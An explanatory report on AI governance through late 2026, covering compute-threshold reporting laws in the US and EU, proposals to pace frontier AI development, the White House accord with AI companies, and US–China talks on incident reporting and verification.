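Governments have so far asked AI companies for reports, mostly about models and safety procedures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the widest American reporting rule. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned runs, and to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform 10^20 FLOP per second.

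That speed is about the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s, the number in the largest known AI data centre in September 2024. The order could have started an official register of American clusters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

| Rule | Threshold | What an official can see | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Runs above 10^26 FLOP; clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second | Current and planned runs, security measures, test results, and the location and power of large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
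| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A notice within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it; technical documents, including training compute, on request | Duties apply since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Published safety plans, summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
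| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, with a similar revenue test | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU rule gives officials the most direct view of a model, because the European Commission can ask a company for access to the model so that experts can test it. But the Act applies to models that companies offer in the European Union, and it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not cover a secret state project.

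None of these laws provides for inspectors to count chips or confirm how much compute a company used. Officials depend on the company's own figures, though a false report can lead to a fine. The California and New York thresholds may also miss some advanced models. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the company's 2026 Claude releases took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

Companies have few duties to report how far AI is automating their research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, found that companies share most of this information voluntarily or not at all. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report confidentially on the risks of using models internally and to give notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations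 are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Independent organisations licensed by the government would assess the companies.

Such a law would give officials much better information about American companies, but officials would still need another way to learn what a foreign government was doing.

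### The politics of pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably.

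On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and proposed three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek whatever agreement they could verify with authoritarian ones. Amodei considers the evaluators essential for checking any promise to slow down and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

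Amodei compares a speed limit on AI that improves itself to the Cold War limits on missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside a data centre. An evaluator inside a company could see more, such as whether researchers were using a new model to develop the next one, but only if somebody let the evaluator in.

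The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the September essay, but Trump did not. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also feared a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

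On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding".

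In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security Newswire), a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies assesses the accord. US law requires those security agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says only that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and that they "will" meet regularly to set standards and best practices. An inspector would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise.

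In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlines a law that would require the companies to assess the risks of training and internal use, accept outside tests and admit evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

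Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, the company postponed pretraining of its next advanced model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also plans to try a 14-day waiting period. That this is much shorter than the proposed 60 to 90 days suggests that waiting is much harder for a company when its competitors do not have to.

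Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the second essay had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics thought it was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and has drafted a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. People who want binding rules therefore disagree about whether to slow AI development or forbid part of it, and inspectors would need to check different things in each case.

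### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have been discussing AI risks since 2023. When a large US delegation came to talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

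Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed the US and Chinese governments. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. But the leaders reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

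An incident channel requires much less of a government than inspections do, but it still needs reliable reports. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. With the 2023 order gone, American officials would have to rely on state laws and what companies chose to tell them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now.

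Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. Such a promise is easy to make because it requires no inspections, and it would be very hard for outsiders to check.

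The two leaders still disagreed about wider rules at the summit. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, according to the Brazilian report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in Veja. Neither government has announced talks on counting chips or inspecting data centres.

Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Amodei supports such controls because a larger American lead would give companies room to be careful. The Chinese government sees them as containment, and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War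 playbook".

The controls may help the United States slow down safely, but they could make China less willing to admit inspectors. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of an AI race, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the country that is behind may sprint if the leader pauses. It stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chips are taken away. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
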